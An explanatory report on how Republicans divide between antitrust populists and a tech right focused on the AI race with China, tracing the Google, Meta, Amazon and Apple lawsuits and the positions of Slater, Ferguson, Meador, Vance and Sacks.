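# The Republican split over antitrust, Big Tech and the AI race with China

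## The agencies, the lawsuits and the two Republican camps

Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Republicans have disagreed about how aggressively the federal government should enforce antitrust law against the largest American technology companies. Big Tech here means Google, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Some Republicans want the government to pursue these companies in court until their power shrinks. Others think competition with China in artificial intelligence matters more, and want fewer legal burdens on American firms while it lasts. Officials within the administration are also divided, and the dispute concerns five lawsuits, two of which the first Trump administration filed.

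### What antitrust law forbids, and who enforces it

American antitrust law allows a company to be big, or even to be a monopoly, so a firm that wins nearly every customer with a better product has broken no law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by unfair means, which in practice means shutting rivals out rather than outcompeting them. The same act forbids competitors to collude, for example by fixing prices, and the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that are likely to harm competition.

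Google's search business shows how hard the line can be to draw. For years Google paid Apple, phone makers, wireless carriers and browser companies to make it the default search engine on new devices. By 2021 these payments came to $26.3 billion a year, almost four times all of Google's other search costs combined, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Users can change the default, but few do. Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, found that the contracts closed about half the market to rivals. A search engine improves by learning from its users' queries and clicks, so rivals with few users could not improve, and device makers had little reason to choose them. Google then spent part of its profits on the next round of contracts.

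Google replies that it won the contracts by having the better product. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it told an appeals court (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government accepts that principle but denies that paying to be the exclusive default is competition on the merits.

Two federal agencies enforce these laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles both antitrust and consumer protection, and Andrew Ferguson has chaired it since January 2025. Congress designed it to have five members, with no more than three from one party, though Trump dismissed both Democratic members in March 2025. The Antitrust Division is part of the Justice Department, so its head answers to the attorney general. Only the Division can bring criminal antitrust charges. Both agencies review mergers and can sue monopolists, and they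 divide the work by company. The Division sued Google and Apple, and the FTC sued Meta and Amazon.

In a monopoly case, a judge usually decides first whether the company broke the law and then, if it did, what remedy to impose. The government may ask for a breakup, in which the court orders the company to sell part of its business. The alternative is a conduct remedy, which changes how the company behaves but leaves it whole. Lawyers call these remedies "structural" and "behavioral", the terms used in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. A breakup takes away the company's means of favouring its own products but disrupts a working business. A conduct remedy is less disruptive, but the company keeps its old incentives and somebody has to monitor it for years.

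### How Republicans came to sue Big Tech

For decades most Republicans distrusted antitrust enforcement and wanted courts to step in only where consumers were clearly harmed, usually through higher prices. That consensus was already weakening when Trump's Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020. Eleven states, all with Republican attorneys general, joined the complaint at the start. A coalition of 38 attorneys general brought a similar suit that December, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Statement from Attorney General Dan Rayfield on Court's Fixes*. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, the same month. Its Republican chairman, Joseph Simons, needed the votes of both Democratic commissioners because his two Republican colleagues voted no.

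Much of the new conservative interest in antitrust came from anger over content moderation, the platforms' decisions about which posts to remove or demote. In October 2020, days before the Google suit, Twitter and Facebook restricted a *New York Post* story about Joe Biden's son Hunter. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, both companies suspended Trump's accounts. Many on the right thought a company that could silence a president had too much power, whatever it charged its customers. This concern continued into Trump's second term. When the government won its second Google case in April 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Prevails in Landmark Antitrust Case Against Google* quoted Attorney General Pamela Bondi on stopping Google from "monopolizing the digital public square".

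The lawsuits concern default contracts, advertising auctions and the purchase of rival companies, and have little to do with speech. A government victory would not settle how any platform treats conservative posts. Google could still rank pages as it likes even if it had to share data with competitors. Those on the right hope for an indirect benefit, that more competition would give users and speakers somewhere else to go.

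The Biden administration kept both suits and added three more, so Trump's second-term officials inherited five.

| Suit | Agency and filing date | Main rulings | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | Antitrust Division, October 2020 | Google liable, August 2024; no breakup, September 2025 | Appeals by both sides pending |
| Google advertising technology | Antitrust Division, January 2023 | Google liable on most claims, April 2025; no breakup, September 2026 | Google appealing; Justice Department left its own appeal open in September |
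| Meta | FTC, December 2020 | Judgment for Meta, November 2025 | FTC appeal pending |
| Amazon | FTC, September 2023 | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss, 2024 | Trial on the court's calendar for February 2027 |
| Apple | Antitrust Division, March 2024 | Judge refused to dismiss the case, June 2025 | Before trial |

### The search case and the part AI played in it

On 2 September 2025 Mehta refused the government's request to make Google sell Chrome, its web browser, but he forbade exclusive distribution contracts, including those for Google's AI app, Gemini. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, and to supply them with search results and text ads for five years while they build their own systems. Google may still pay to be the default, provided its partners can change the default every year.

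Mehta wrote, "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case." Nobody at the 2023 trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but they were a central subject of the remedies hearing in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) attributed the outcome to this change, as did plenty of other coverage.

That reading is a little too simple. Mehta's stated reason for not forcing a sale of Chrome was that the link between Google's offence and its monopoly was not strong enough to justify one. He wrote that the plaintiffs had "overreached" in going after assets that Google had not used to impose its illegal restraints. AI more clearly affected his decision on the payments. He found them "more palatable" than before because AI companies, unlike older search engines, had the money to compete with Google for defaults. AI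 also made one part of the order tougher, since AI companies that plan to compete in search can claim Google's data too. Throughout, Mehta treated AI companies as possible rivals to Google. This differs from the race argument, that competition with China is a reason to ease legal burdens on American technology firms.

Google appealed in January 2026. The Justice Department and the states appealed on 3 February, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Gail Slater, who had led the Antitrust Division since March 2025, lost her post later that month, but their appeal continued. On 28 July the government filed its main brief, which MLex summarised in *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026).

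The U.S. Department of Justice no longer asks for the sale of Chrome. It now wants a ban on Google's payments for search defaults, which would be a stronger conduct remedy. Mehta had conceded that such a ban could bring "a much-needed thaw" and that without one Google could outbid everyone else. He declined to impose it because Apple, Mozilla and other partners might lose revenue, which could in turn affect phones and browsers. He also had before him a study suggesting that a ban would cut Google's market share but leave users worse off, since most prefer Google. The study did not measure what users would gain in the long run from restored competition.

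The government's answer relies on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company du Pont. The government reads it to mean that a judge must first make sure a remedy restores competition, and may weigh hardship to others only when choosing between remedies that would work. It says Mehta never took the first step. Framing the complaint as a legal error is tactically useful because appeals courts give trial judges wide discretion over remedies, but treat a material legal error as an abuse of that discretion. Google's side also has a fair point, because Mehta said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

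The brief also shows that in the summer of 2026 Trump's own Justice Department was treating the rise of AI as a reason to speed up antitrust enforcement, contrary to the race argument. The government's lawyers wrote that chatbots may threaten Google's dominance, but that "a competitive window may close" if Google can use its monopoly profits to hold them off.

The two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. That date appears unconfirmed, since the final version of the government's brief, dated 21 October, still bore the notice "oral argument not yet scheduled". Meanwhile, the two sides are still fighting over how to carry out the existing order. Google has told Mehta's court that enforcers are demanding measures beyond what he intended, Law360 reported in *Google Says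 DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### Advertising technology and Meta

The second Google case concerns the software that sells advertising space on websites. When a page loads, a publisher's ad server offers the space to an exchange, where advertisers bid for it. Google owns leading tools at each step and held 91 percent of the market for publisher ad servers, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, found that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for ad servers and exchanges and had unlawfully tied its ad server and exchange together. She rejected a claim about advertiser networks.

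The government wanted Google to sell its ad exchange, AdX. Government lawyers warned that if Google kept all the parts of its ad business, it could manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect" (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). Judge Brinkema rejected the sale in a two-page order on 2 September 2026 and set a 30-day deadline for a final judgment (Rijo, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, 2026).

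The court unsealed Brinkema's full opinion later that month. She wrote that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Montoya (2026), a critic of the decision, gives the fullest account of her reasons in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. Brinkema thought that a breakup was too complex and that rules on data sharing and compatibility could achieve the same result, and she faulted the government for having no committed buyer. She also thought AI might threaten "the stability and growth" of this kind of advertising, though she accepted that AI had made less progress there than in search. Montoya objects that interested buyers had testified, and that no buyer commits before inspecting the business.

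The order requires Google to let its ad server work with rival exchanges on the same terms as with AdX, and bars it from steering advertisers' bids towards its own products. A monitor will check compliance for six years, rather than the fifteen the government had asked for. The Justice Department praised the remedies and said it might still appeal the court's refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. By late October, publishers with their own claims against Google were arguing that the company's appeal should not delay their trial, as Law360 reported in *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

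The FTC has done worse against Meta. It argued that Facebook had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to remove threats to its monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning services for keeping up with friends and family. But the market changed during the case, and in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. He held that the FTC had to prove Meta has a monopoly now, and that it had failed because people move freely between Meta's apps, TikTok and YouTube.

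Ferguson's FTC appealed and in October 2026 was still asking the court to reinstate the suit, MediaPost reported in *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Meta responds that friends' posts now make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's news feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby and long-time Republican ally, has also urged the court not to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. Business-minded conservatives' opposition to these suits predates the AI race and does not depend on it.

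### The two camps

The antitrust populists see concentrated corporate power as a threat to citizens, much as other conservatives see big government. They want strong enforcement, and breakups where courts will grant them. Slater and Ferguson gave this programme its conservative name, "America First antitrust", and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is among its best-known allies in Congress. The populists think AI makes the lawsuits more urgent, because the firms that already control search, app stores and online advertising are well placed to control AI too.

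The tech right consists of Republican-aligned technology investors, founders and officials who want light rules so that American AI companies can move fast. Its most prominent voice in government has been David Sacks, the venture investor whom Trump made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Its outlook shaped the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". People in this camp rely on the race argument, which even someone who dislikes Google can accept if they believe that falling behind China would be worse than leaving some American companies too powerful.

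The two camps are loose tendencies with no membership or agreed platform, and some people belong partly to both. Vice President JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, has praised Lina Khan, the FTC chair under Biden whom much of Silicon Valley detested. Trump's administrations have sued Google and Facebook and appealed when they lost, yet Trump has called European attempts to curb Big Tech deliberately anti-American, as Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* noted. Commercial interests can also align with both camps. An investor in a young AI company may well want Washington not to regulate AI and also want a judge to make Google hand over its search data.

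## The case for keeping up antitrust enforcement

The antitrust populists begin with a concern about power, and most of their argument would apply even if China had no AI industry. Gail Slater made the argument at Notre Dame Law School on 28 April 2025, in her first formal address as head of the Antitrust Division.

### Monopoly as a threat to liberty

In *The Conservative Roots of America First Antitrust Enforcement*, Slater began by arguing that conservatives fear government because it can take away people's freedom to choose, and that a monopolist does the same to its customers, workers and suppliers. She traced the idea from the colonists who resented the East India Company's monopoly, through the Midwestern farmers who organised against the railways, to Senator John Sherman, the Ohio Republican behind the 1890 antitrust act. Borrowing from the writer Sohrab Ahmari, she said that people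 who fear "Tyranny.gov" should also fear "Tyranny.com". She thinks online platforms have a kind of power the railways never had, because they control communication as well as commerce.

Her second principle was respect for the text of the statutes and for Supreme Court precedent, "both old and new". Following the old precedents could change merger enforcement a good deal. In the 1960s the Court condemned mergers at market shares that later enforcers, persuaded by newer economics, allowed, and it has never overruled those decisions. An official who treats them as binding can challenge more mergers without a new law. Slater said she had an open mind about how much weight to give the older rulings.

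She also prefers lawsuits to regulation, and compared antitrust to a scalpel and regulation to a sledgehammer. In her view, a lawsuit burdens only a company that has broken the law, and only until competition is restored, whereas a regulation binds the whole industry indefinitely and lobbyists can bend it in favour of the biggest firms. She cited banking, where some people wondered after 2008 whether the new financial rules would have been necessary if the industry had been less concentrated. This reasoning lets the populists present antitrust as part of Trump's deregulation programme.

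Mark Meador, a Republican FTC commissioner and former aide to Senator Mike Lee of Utah, wrote in *Antitrust Policy for the Conservative* (2025) that "big is bad," and that conservatives accept this about government but treat saying it about business as taboo. He grants that large firms can have lower costs. To the usual objection that a company has no police force and its customers deal with it by choice, he replies that a company can coerce people without force if it can cut them off from commerce, speech and even a bank account. He says this power is equally dangerous however the company gained it.

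Whether a monopoly is legal depends partly on how it arose, as Meador accepted in *Antitrust for Digital Markets* (2026). So "big is bad" gives officials a reason to scrutinize large firms, but no judge could use it as a legal test.

Meador also rejects the suspicion that conservatives took up antitrust only because platforms removed their posts. He argued in *Antitrust Myth Busting* (2025) that groceries, healthcare and energy need competition too. When he worked in the Senate, lobbyists warned him that a crackdown on Big Tech would spread to every industry, an outcome he welcomes ("God willing").

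### Ferguson on regulation and AI

Nine days after Slater's speech, Andrew Ferguson applied much the same reasoning to AI when he addressed competition officials from around the world in Edinburgh. In *Competition in the 21st Century* (2025), he argued that private monopolies first hurt people as consumers and workers, by raising prices, lowering wages and blocking rivals. Economic power can then become political power, as he believes it did in 2020, when platforms suppressed posts about Covid and the presidential election. He concedes that antitrust law does not address censorship directly, but he expects enforcement against economic power to limit its political use as a side effect.

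Ferguson then argued that government should act only after a harm has occurred. Under this approach, an enforcer has to identify specific conduct, prove that it hurts consumers or workers, and fit the remedy to the injury. He admitted that this would miss some problems, but he preferred it because rules written in advance burden everyone and because powerful firms lobby for rules that keep rivals out, which he said he had seen as a senior Senate lawyer. He cited the European Union's Digital Markets Act as an example of what to avoid. The act places standing duties on large platforms it calls "gatekeepers", five of the seven of which were American at the time, and allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

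He added that AI might be "the first real competitive challenge to Big Tech incumbents in decades", and that heavy rules imposed now would stifle the challengers and entrench the companies the government is suing. Such rules might also push AI developers towards countries hostile to the United States.

The tech right could accept nearly all of this. It parts with Ferguson over dominant companies that use contracts or acquisitions to hold off challengers, because he wants enforcers to step in. His argument also assumes that the challengers are independent of the incumbents. Google and Meta build their own leading models, and Microsoft and Amazon have put billions of dollars into OpenAI and Anthropic. If Big Tech owns or finances much of its competition, light regulation will do little to weaken it, and enforcers will have to rely on the lawsuits, which are slow. Ferguson noted that the FTC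 needed more than five years to get from opening its Meta investigation to trial.

### A change of emphasis in 2026

By the spring of 2026 the FTC had lost that case and a judge had refused to break up Google. On 19 March Ferguson told a conservative antitrust forum in Washington that the future of America First antitrust lay in consumer protection, the law against deceiving or cheating customers. *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026) argues that monopoly cases take years, that expert witnesses alone can cost tens of millions of dollars, and that judges hesitate to restructure a market even after the government wins. Federal enforcers also generally cannot recover money for victims of antitrust violations. Consumer protection cases, he said, are cheaper and easier to explain, and they often end in refunds. He cited Amazon, which paid a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion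 in refunds after the FTC accused it of signing people up for its Prime subscription without their consent.

Ferguson said he did not mean to downplay antitrust, and listed his agency's merger challenges and its appeal against Meta. But antitrust and consumer protection law address different harms. A company can be honest with its customers and still shut out every rival, and a refund to Prime subscribers does nothing for a competing retailer. Consumer protection is also much easier to reconcile with the argument about the AI race with China, whether or not Ferguson had that in mind.

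Ferguson has also become more relaxed about company size, or at least says so more often. "Big is not necessarily bad," he said in *Current Issues and the Future of Competition Law* (2026), remarks he prepared for a conference in Budapest. He argued that companies that compete globally often need scale, and that over-vigorous enforcement had helped make Europe less competitive. This is hard to reconcile with Meador's slogan. A week later Ferguson warned that the American economy would be in "serious trouble" if the country fell behind in AI, according to Vasant's *FTC chairman warns of 'serious trouble' if US doesn't dominate AI space* (2026). In April he told senators that the FTC should not become an overarching regulator of AI, Koenig reported in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (2026).

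In August the Federal Trade Commission chairman called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious", and David Sacks agrees. The chairman cited the near-weekly release of new models by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He also thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling. He was more worried about chips, power and construction, where an existing monopolist could squeeze AI developers or a company could gain control of a bottleneck through acquisitions.

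Ferguson has therefore not exempted AI from antitrust, but he now looks for problems among the suppliers rather than the models. The government is suing two of the four developers he named as signs of healthy competition, alleging that they are monopolists. A firm can dominate search and still face fierce rivals in AI, so this is not quite a contradiction. But his examples fit poorly with the hope he expressed in Edinburgh that AI would challenge the incumbents.

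### JD Vance's two tribes

Vance has moved further than Ferguson. In 2021 he filed a brief in an Ohio lawsuit that sought to have Google declared a public utility, Roll Call reported. In February 2024 he called for the company's breakup after its AI model mixed up the races of historical figures. A few days later, at a conference held by Bloomberg and the startup investor Y Combinator, he said that Lina Khan was one of the few Biden officials "doing a pretty good job", the Washington Examiner reported.

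He argued at that conference, in remarks Meador quotes at length, that private power can be as dangerous as public power. He mocked Republicans for the "weird idea" that nothing can be tyrannical if the free market produced it. He added that the market was less free than they supposed, because the companies enjoyed regulatory privileges and protection from liability. The Capitol Forum, a news service that covers competition policy, thought he cared less about competition itself than Biden's enforcers did, and more about the companies' control of online speech. The timing of his call to break up Google fits that reading.

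In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit incumbents, according to the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. He promised to keep Big Tech and "little tech", meaning startups, on "a level playing field", The Daily Signal reported.

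A journalist suggested that the speech had exposed a tension between technology optimists and populists. Vance responded in March at a Washington summit organised by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, calling himself "a proud member of both tribes", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He said that globalization's demand for cheap labour had been bad for innovation, so workers and inventors had been on the same side all along, according to NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism*. This argument may reconcile the two groups over jobs and trade, but not over antitrust, because the populists want to sue some of the firms that the optimists are counting on.

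Vance is still suspicious of incumbents and concerned for workers, but his remedy has changed. In 2024 he wanted the government to break Google up, and in 2025 he wanted it to avoid writing rules that would favour companies like Google. He called for no breakup in either speech. He is still close to the enforcers. Slater used to advise him on economic policy, and Vance and Ferguson chair the administration's Anti-Fraud Task Force together. Vance has called Ferguson "my very good friend", in remarks transcribed in Grabien's *J.D. Vance*. None of this shows which he would put first if a particular lawsuit conflicted with the AI race.

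### The Heritage Foundation and Project 2025

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that did much of the planning for a second Trump term, also came to support antitrust enforcement out of anger about online censorship. In its 2022 report *Combating Big Tech's Totalitarianism*, Kara Frederick treated censorship as the companies' main offence and proposed antitrust enforcement as one of several remedies, along with narrower legal immunity for platforms that remove lawful posts. Meador thanks her for comments on his 2025 paper.

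Project 2025, Heritage's programme for the next Republican president, included a chapter on the FTC by Adam Candeub, a law professor who had served in the first Trump administration. Candeub argued that companies were using economic power to undermine democratic institutions and civil society, and that antitrust could properly address this. He acknowledged that conservatives disagree. Some would leave antitrust to the Justice Department alone, some doubt that the FTC should exist, and others are wary of giving it a bigger role in policing the internet.

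Candeub's answer to the doubters was partly tactical. He wrote that conservatives cannot "unilaterally disarm" until the administrative state shrinks. For example, he wanted the FTC to investigate companies that coordinate on environmental and social goals. Ferguson's FTC and the Justice Department have since filed a joint brief supporting claims that the asset manager BlackRock took part in a conspiracy to cut coal production for political ends.

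The tactical argument is a weaker case for enforcement than Slater's. If conservatives should use antitrust mainly because their opponents can use it too, then a conservative who thinks it is hurting American AI companies has a good reason to stop. Meador seems to see the problem. In his *Keynote Address* (2026) to a technology conference in Palo Alto, he said that antitrust is not a weapon for use against "politically disfavored economic sectors".

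### Does enforcement help against China?

Showing that antitrust lawsuits do American AI no harm would be enough to answer the race argument, but Slater argued that enforcement can help. She had not mentioned the contest with China at Notre Dame, but she made it her theme at Georgetown University in September 2025. Effective remedies against monopolists "can help America win any global technological race", she said in *Unleashing Innovation the American Way* (2025). She argued that China relies on central control and "national champion monopolists", and that central planning works no better when a corporation does it than when a political party does.

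Slater cited three past antitrust cases. A 1956 settlement required AT&T, then the national telephone monopoly, to license its patents, including those on the transistor. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, later credited the settlement with starting the independent semiconductor industry. AT&T still dominated telephones, and for years it fought to stop the Texan inventor Thomas Carter from connecting his wireless handset to its network. In the second case, AT&T warned that the suit would make America lose the Cold War, but Ronald Reagan's Justice Department eventually broke the company up. Slater credits the breakup with the competitive wireless industry that followed. In her third example, a settlement in the early 2000s stopped Microsoft from using Windows to shut out other companies' software, which gave Google and Apple room to grow.

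One of the three remedies was a breakup, and the other two were conduct remedies. That helped Slater's argument, because Judge Mehta had refused to order the sale of Chrome two weeks earlier. But the AT&T record supports conduct remedies less than she implied. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues, whose study of the 1956 settlement she cites, found that licensing the patents increased innovation, mostly by young and small companies, but only outside telephone equipment. Within that industry, AT&T could still shut out rivals, and the patents helped them little. If the same holds for AI, rivals will gain less from Google's data than the government hopes unless they can also reach Google's users.

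Her examples are also better evidence about innovation at home than about rivalry abroad. The Soviet Union did not compete commercially with AT&T, whereas China now competes with American technology companies. The later history of telephone equipment also complicates the use of AT&T as proof that antitrust wins technology races. AT&T's manufacturing arm became Lucent, which declined and merged with a French company in 2006, and the world's largest supplier of network equipment is now Huawei, a Chinese company. How much the breakup contributed to this is open to dispute, since Lucent also made many mistakes of its own.

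Meador made a version of Slater's argument four months before she did. In his "myth busting" speech, he said that people who think America needs national champions confuse market power with competitiveness, and that deferring to powerful firms makes the economy less competitive and supply chains less secure. He pointed out that China was moving towards competition among several firms. He also accused companies of invoking the threat from China while investing in partnerships that advance Chinese technology, though he named none of them.

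Meador described a more specific mechanism in his Palo Alto speech. Large technology companies had been hiring key people from AI startups without formally buying the companies, which can keep a deal below the threshold for merger review. If they do this to keep talent away from rivals, a promising line of work may stop. He linked scrutiny of such deals to "winning the AI race in the right way".

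Ferguson has made no comparable claim. When he talks about AI and foreign competition, he criticizes regulation, and he defends antitrust by arguing that a carefully aimed lawsuit does no damage. Melissa Holyoak, then another Republican FTC commissioner, was more cautious still. She expected the market for AI models to consolidate and wanted enforcers to watch for companies that attract developers with open access and later restrict it. But she said in *Antitrust and AI* (2025) that officials who tried to decide how many competitors there should be might "allow a foreign firm to win the market".

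### The free-market objection

Free-market conservatives think the populists are putting American technology at risk. Reason's *Mark Meador's Nomination to the Federal Trade Commission Is Bad News* (2024) argues that Meador's hostility to large companies would compromise Trump's goal of technological dominance. The Lexington Institute (2024), a think tank that writes mostly about defence, said that a single chip factory can cost $20 billion and that only major technology companies have the means and incentive to pursue the most advanced technologies.

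The populists can concede that AI is expensive, as Ferguson already does, and the search case is about Google's contracts, not its size. The Lexington Institute's stronger claim is less convincing now that OpenAI and Anthropic have become leading AI developers without being part of Big Tech. But both relied heavily on Big Tech's money and computing power, so their success doesn't clearly support the populists either.

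A broader complaint is that the populists have abandoned a legal test that worked. Since the late 1970s, American courts have mostly asked whether a company's conduct hurt consumers. An essay in ProMarket pointed out that even Biden's enforcers, who wanted to move beyond that test, won most of their victories by meeting it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called the new conservative antitrust a "dangerous overreaction" in *Toward a Truly "America First" Antitrust* (2025), its reply to an article by Meador. The legal scholar Gus Hurwitz doubts that the movement will leave a lasting mark, but Meador has said that the party's populist turn is here to stay, according to the Washington Examiner's *FTC commissioner says populist shift among Republicans is here to stay*.

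The underlying disagreement is about which enforcement mistakes do more harm. Free-market conservatives, following Judge Frank Easterbrook, have long argued that wrongly punishing a company is worse than wrongly sparing one, because new competitors will eventually wear down a monopoly, while a bad precedent can discourage useful conduct for decades. Meador reads the statutes as showing that Congress was more afraid of too little enforcement. He also denies that fast-moving markets need less of it. He argues that a company's advantages compound in digital markets, so unlawful conduct becomes harder to undo the longer it lasts.

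Each side can find support in the Meta case. TikTok grew into a serious rival while the government was still litigating, much as free-market conservatives would have predicted. But the FTC sued eight years after Facebook bought Instagram, and by the time a judge ruled, nobody could say what Instagram would have become on its own.

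## The case for putting the AI race first

The tech right's argument depends on China in a way that the populists' does not. Its best-known advocate in Washington, David Sacks, began Trump's second term as the White House "AI czar". Reuters reported that he gave up that title on 26 March 2026, saying his time as a special government employee had ended. Such employees can keep working in the private sector but may serve the government for no more than 130 days.

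Sacks now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside experts. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that almost all of its first 13 members were current or former chief executives of major technology companies. Axios reports in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* that he has kept his influence in the new role.

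### Why Sacks thinks America could lose

Sacks argues first that the American lead is small. In June 2025 he told a conference of technology executives that China was "maybe" three to six months behind, CIO Dive reported. He said people had recently believed, wrongly, that the United States was far enough ahead to do as it liked. That January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that it said rivalled the leading American ones at a much lower price. Sacks doubted the claimed price but took the model seriously.

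David Sacks credits private companies with America's lead in AI. He thinks Washington should help them build data centres, find energy and sell abroad, and otherwise "let the private sector cook". In June 2026 he told Fox Business that the country could lose the race if it created an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He now thought America was six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). If the lead is that short, any rule that makes a company wait for permission uses up part of it. In August 2026 he predicted long queues of models waiting for tests, and said China "will not adopt the same constraints" (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

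For Sacks, winning means getting the world to run on American technology as well as having the best model. He said in 2025 that if Huawei had 80 percent of the market in five years, "that means we lost". He therefore opposes making companies ask Washington before they sell AI chips abroad. People who want a harder line on Beijing have criticized him for this, and he replied that he considers himself "a China hawk", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025).

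Sacks's warnings grew sharper in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, or building the part of a website that users see. Sacks called this "concerning" and wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone could run it. Axios pointed out that American regulators have no direct control over that.

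Kimi K3 is good evidence that the lead is small, but weaker evidence that regulation was shrinking the lead. Congress had imposed no approval requirement, and Trump's framework for giving the government early access to models was voluntary and only weeks old. Sacks's claim about Chinese rules also needs qualifying, since Kahn notes that China's laws on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's. Since 2023 China has also required companies to put public chatbots through a security assessment and register them with its internet regulator, largely to control political content. Those rules serve different purposes from the safety tests Sacks opposes, but they still require Chinese companies to ask permission.

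Sacks accepts that some models are dangerous. He described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon" and says he would support targeted measures where there is evidence of a problem. But in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says the broader alarm about AI "is becoming a panic".

The antitrust populists are divided over regulating AI, so they have no common reply to this part of his case. Ferguson largely agrees that heavy rules would hurt AI. Senator Josh Hawley disagrees. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to put their most advanced models through a federal testing programme before releasing them.

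### Fewer rules, state laws and antitrust

The race argument could support three separate policies, though people often treat it as a general case for leaving technology companies alone. The government could impose fewer rules on AI, override the states' AI laws, or enforce antitrust law less strictly. Sacks has argued for the first two, but he does not appear to have called publicly for the government to drop its monopoly suits.

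His reasoning about delay also doesn't carry over easily to antitrust. A testing requirement would delay every developer it covered, while a monopoly suit burdens one company and may not affect when that company releases a model. The order requiring Google to share search data could even help its American rivals move faster. Anyone who wants weaker antitrust enforcement because of China has to show that these particular lawsuits slow American AI down.

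Republicans have fought openly over whether states should regulate AI. In the summer of 2025 Trump's tax and spending bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which a Senate version tied to $500 million in broadband money. Sacks complained that about 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that Congress should not block state protections before it had passed its own, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The White House then tried a milder approach in its AI Action Plan, telling agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money but promising not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president cannot repeal state laws by executive order,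 and in June 2026 Sacks was still asking Congress for "one rulebook" to replace the varying state laws. The populists' best reply is Blackburn's, because overriding the states before Congress acts would leave many harms with no specific rule. Sacks's best point is that a small company can hardly follow fifty sets of rules. Neither argument has much bearing on the Google cases, in which state attorneys general are relying on antitrust law.

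### Sacks on monopoly

Sacks has spoken in favour of competition more than his side in this dispute might suggest. In November 2022, when his friend Elon Musk had just bought Twitter and was quarrelling with Apple, Sacks called Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon "gatekeepers", Fortune (2022) reported. Musk agreed and complained that Apple and Google controlled access to most of the internet through their app stores. The Justice Department's later suit against Apple also concerns the company's power over what runs on the iPhone.

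In August 2025, while still at the White House, Sacks listed competition among the reasons America was doing well. He wrote that five major American companies were "vigorously competing" on the most advanced models, which "helps America win the AI race", and that the country had so far avoided a "monopolistic outcome" in which one entity held all the power. He also expected freely available models to offer most of the capability at a fraction of the cost. He called the situation "Goldilocks", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, but acknowledged that it could change.

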